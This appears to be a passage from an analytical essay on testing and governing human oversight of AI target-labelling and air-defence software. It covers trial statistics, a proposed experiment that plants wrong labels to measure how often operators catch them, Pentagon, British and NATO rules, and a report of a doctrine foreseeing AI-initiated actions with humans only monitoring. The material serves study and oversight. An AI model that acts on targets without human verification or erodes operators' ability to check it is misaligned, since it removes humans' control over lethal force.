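The number of trials also limits what a faultless run can prove. If the true failure rate is p and trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 4.9% for a rate of 1% and 300 trials. So after 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 1%. In general, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faultless trials. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, a 1% failure rate would mean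 three or four wrong targets every day.

Testing the machine and the operator separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose the software makes no mistakes in 300 natural cases, and operators catch all 30 errors planted in a second test. The software's error rate is then below about 1% and the operators' miss rate below about 10%, so fewer than one case in 1,000 should end in an uncaught error. This takes 330 trials instead of 3,000. But confidence is slightly lower, about 90%, because either limit could be wrong, and the method relies on the strong assumption that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

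The assumption that trials are independent is also a strong one. Three hundred aircraft in one evening's exercise share the same weather, sensors and opponent, so they may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent trials. When a supplier replaces the model, the count of successes has to restart from zero.

### A trial of the avatar, the view and the filter

None of the experiments described so far varied all three features separately with trained operators. The following trial could, and it is within reach of a large air force or navy. It needs 48 qualified air-defence operators for about two days each, and three features that the organisers switch independently:

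- **Avatar:** the same synthetic voice reads the same messages, either with an animated face or with a blank panel of equal size. This isolates the face. A laboratory more interested in speech would compare the voice with written text instead.
- **View:** a flat map with shaded hills, or a perspective scene that the operator can rotate. Both use the same symbols and altitude posts.
- **Filter:** the display shows all 200 tracks, or software removes those with low threat scores and leaves a list of them that the operator can open.

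That makes eight combinations. After a day of training with advice that is nearly always right, each operator works through eight 20-minute scenarios, one per combination. The organisers rotate the order of the combinations and the scenario paired with each, so that the effect of practice or an easy scenario isn't mistaken for the benefit of a display. The first two DASH experiments lacked this check.

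Each scenario contains 40 labels, one every 30 seconds, to keep the operator under time pressure. One label is wrong and might, for example, mark an airliner as hostile although its route and climb show otherwise. One real attacker gets a low threat score, so it is hidden when the filter is on and appears without any warning when the filter is off. Someone other than the vendor writes these faults. Like a responsible commander, the organisers tell operators that the system can make mistakes, but they do not say how often.

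The main measures are how many correct labels and how many wrong labels each operator accepts, and how many unflagged attackers each operator finds. Operators answer the SAGAT questions and complete the NASA-TLX at the end of each scenario, because freezing it midway would make them more alert just before a fault.

With 48 operators who catch about 60% of the wrong labels, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a change of roughly 14 percentage points due to any one feature. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores that some people react to a feature more than others do. The trial would have the same chance of detecting that the avatar's effect on errors depends on the filter only if that effect differed by about 28 points with and without the filter. Detecting a 14-point difference would take four times as many operators.

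The first fault should be analyzed separately because it is the only one operators encounter with their trust intact, as most would at a real console. But each operator has only one first fault, so testing any feature means comparing 24 people with 24 others, which would reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points. A two-day test also can't reproduce months of uneventful watches. An armed force could partly make up for both limits by continuing to plant faults in routine exercises after the system enters service.

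### The rules on interfaces

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be easy for trained operators to follow, for instance by showing which steps they perform and which the system performs. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and include opponents who take countermeasures.

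These clauses address real failures. In 2003, a Patriot officer did not foresee the effect of an order, and the Gettysburg's operators did not know about a friend-or-foe fault. But the clauses don't limit how much wrong advice operators may accept or how long they may take to notice a fault, so two testers could apply them to the same console and disagree.

The wording has become somewhat more specific since the first version. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required an understandable interface with "traceable" feedback. The 2023 text changes "traceable" to "transparent", adds the example about who does what, and requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, links this last requirement to deep learning, which began advancing rapidly in 2012 and often produces results that are hard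 to explain.

The directive's scope is a bigger problem for command systems than its wording, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". That exclusion could plausibly cover software that ranks targets but leaves the firing to another system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but someone would still have to decide whether the definition includes a map that only highlights vehicles.

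The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. In 2021 an American colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that policy obliged the military to keep a human in the decision cycle, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". Fully autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or mass attacks under an operator's supervision, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the second exemption. The systems that leave an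 operator the least time to judge therefore don't need senior review, although the directive's interface clauses still apply to them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The clauses quoted above come from the 2023 text, so a test team should check them against the update before relying on them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the existing directive doesn't set out specific testing protocols for AI, although the directive does order several Pentagon offices to write testable requirements. Congress may also legislate. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had backed rules of its own, but the panel's approval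 doesn't make them law.

More technical documents sit below the directive. Revision H of MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human engineering standard, dates from September 2020 and gives criteria for legibility, colour, alarms, controls and workstation layout, among other things. A contract can make these criteria binding, but a display could meet all of them and still show a false label. The Pentagon's manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including those that only make recommendations. The department's AI office has also issued non-binding guidance for test teams on testing how people and AI-enabled systems work together, including usability, workload and trust.

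Pentagon AI projects may not follow such guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding. The division that teaches the principles had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. The test office, DOT&E, has also shrunk, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to about half its staff in May 2025.

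Britain has separate rules for AI and for human factors. In JSP 936, published in November 2024, the Ministry of Defence instructs its teams on how to make AI dependable. Defence Standard 00-251 covers fitting systems to the people who use them. NATO's members agreed six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them in a revised strategy in 2024. One of them, governability, calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction". As with the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", whoever applies the principle must decide what is appropriate.

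### Is approving a machine's option an act of judgement?

In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The report also describes a revision of the US targeting doctrine, approved in April without an announcement, which foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine adds that future warfare may require complete autonomy. This doesn't contradict the official, who was describing present practice rather than a possible future, but the assurance may not hold for long.

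Rather than offer a bare assurance, armed forces can make the better argument that pressing "approve" is the last of many human decisions and shouldn't be examined alone. Commanders have always approved options that others prepared. A general who signs a target list hasn't seen the raw intelligence and relies on staff to filter it. People also exercise judgement earlier, when they choose the types of target, the area, the period and the minimum confidence required for a label. The United States has long argued in UN talks that human judgement over force doesn't require manual control of each weapon.

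Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) develop this into a theory in *Meaningful Human Command*. They find "meaningful human control", the phrase most critics use, too limiting because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would rather extend mission command, in which a leader states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. But mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and they judge that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. For example, it isn't clear that targeting software would notice when an order no longer makes sense, as a lieutenant is expected to.

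*Trust in AI*, written from a British perspective by the think tank RUSI, argues that more human oversight will not prevent misuse of the technology, and that forces should change their training, command structures and culture so that commanders can challenge their artificial teammates. The experiments support part of this, since a second person watching the same filtered screen adds little. But they don't support giving up checks on individual cases, where operators have a chance to catch a wrong label.

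The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and to take precautions. In papers published since 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that these duties fall on people, who can't hand them to a machine, and that software may inform their decisions but must not replace their judgement. On this view, an officer who approves a strike without the time or information to weigh it has not met these duties, even if the log records a human approval.

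In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) collect the main worries about decision-support software: that it will worsen automation bias and the bias towards acting, harm more civilians, and weaken people's control over military systems. They also cite a scholar who defends deferring to such software under certain conditions. They argue that objections to one kind of system often don't apply to another, and that debates about "AI" in general get nowhere. Their advice is useful here because approving a label for a radar track, which the operator can compare with its speed and route, is different from approving a ready-made strike with an estimate of civilian deaths that nobody present can reproduce.

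The comparison with a human staff is central but holds only in part. A commander can ask a staff officer how they know something and hear them hesitate, and the officer may be punished for negligence. Staff officers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model repeats the same mistake wherever an army uses it. But the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data without any AI, so a fair comparison uses what people actually do under pressure rather than an ideal of careful deliberation.

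Part of the dispute can be measured. An approval is an act of judgement only if the operator would have refused a bad option. Someone who approved everything would score 90% with the machine in the earlier example but contribute nothing. Operator A contributes something, and Operator B contributes much more. An armed force that says its officers exercise judgement could plant faulty options while they work at their normal pace and publish how many they refuse. The result may not be reassuring if they have 14 seconds per strike.

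Planted errors can't test everything the Red Cross cares about, because no simulator can score how officers weigh civilian lives as right or wrong. But the organisers could test whether officers weigh them at all by showing two comparable groups the same strike, one with an estimate of 2 civilian deaths and the other with an estimate of 20. If both groups approve the strike at the same rate, the estimate has made no difference to the decision.

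Diplomats are moving away from a fixed requirement for human control. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing a Washington Post article, reports that in September 2026 the American and Russian delegations had several requirements removed from the group's draft. A human would have had to verify an AI-selected target before a strike, and systems would have had to operate "predictably" and "reliably". If the draft stays that way, each state will decide for itself how much an operator must know before approving a strike.
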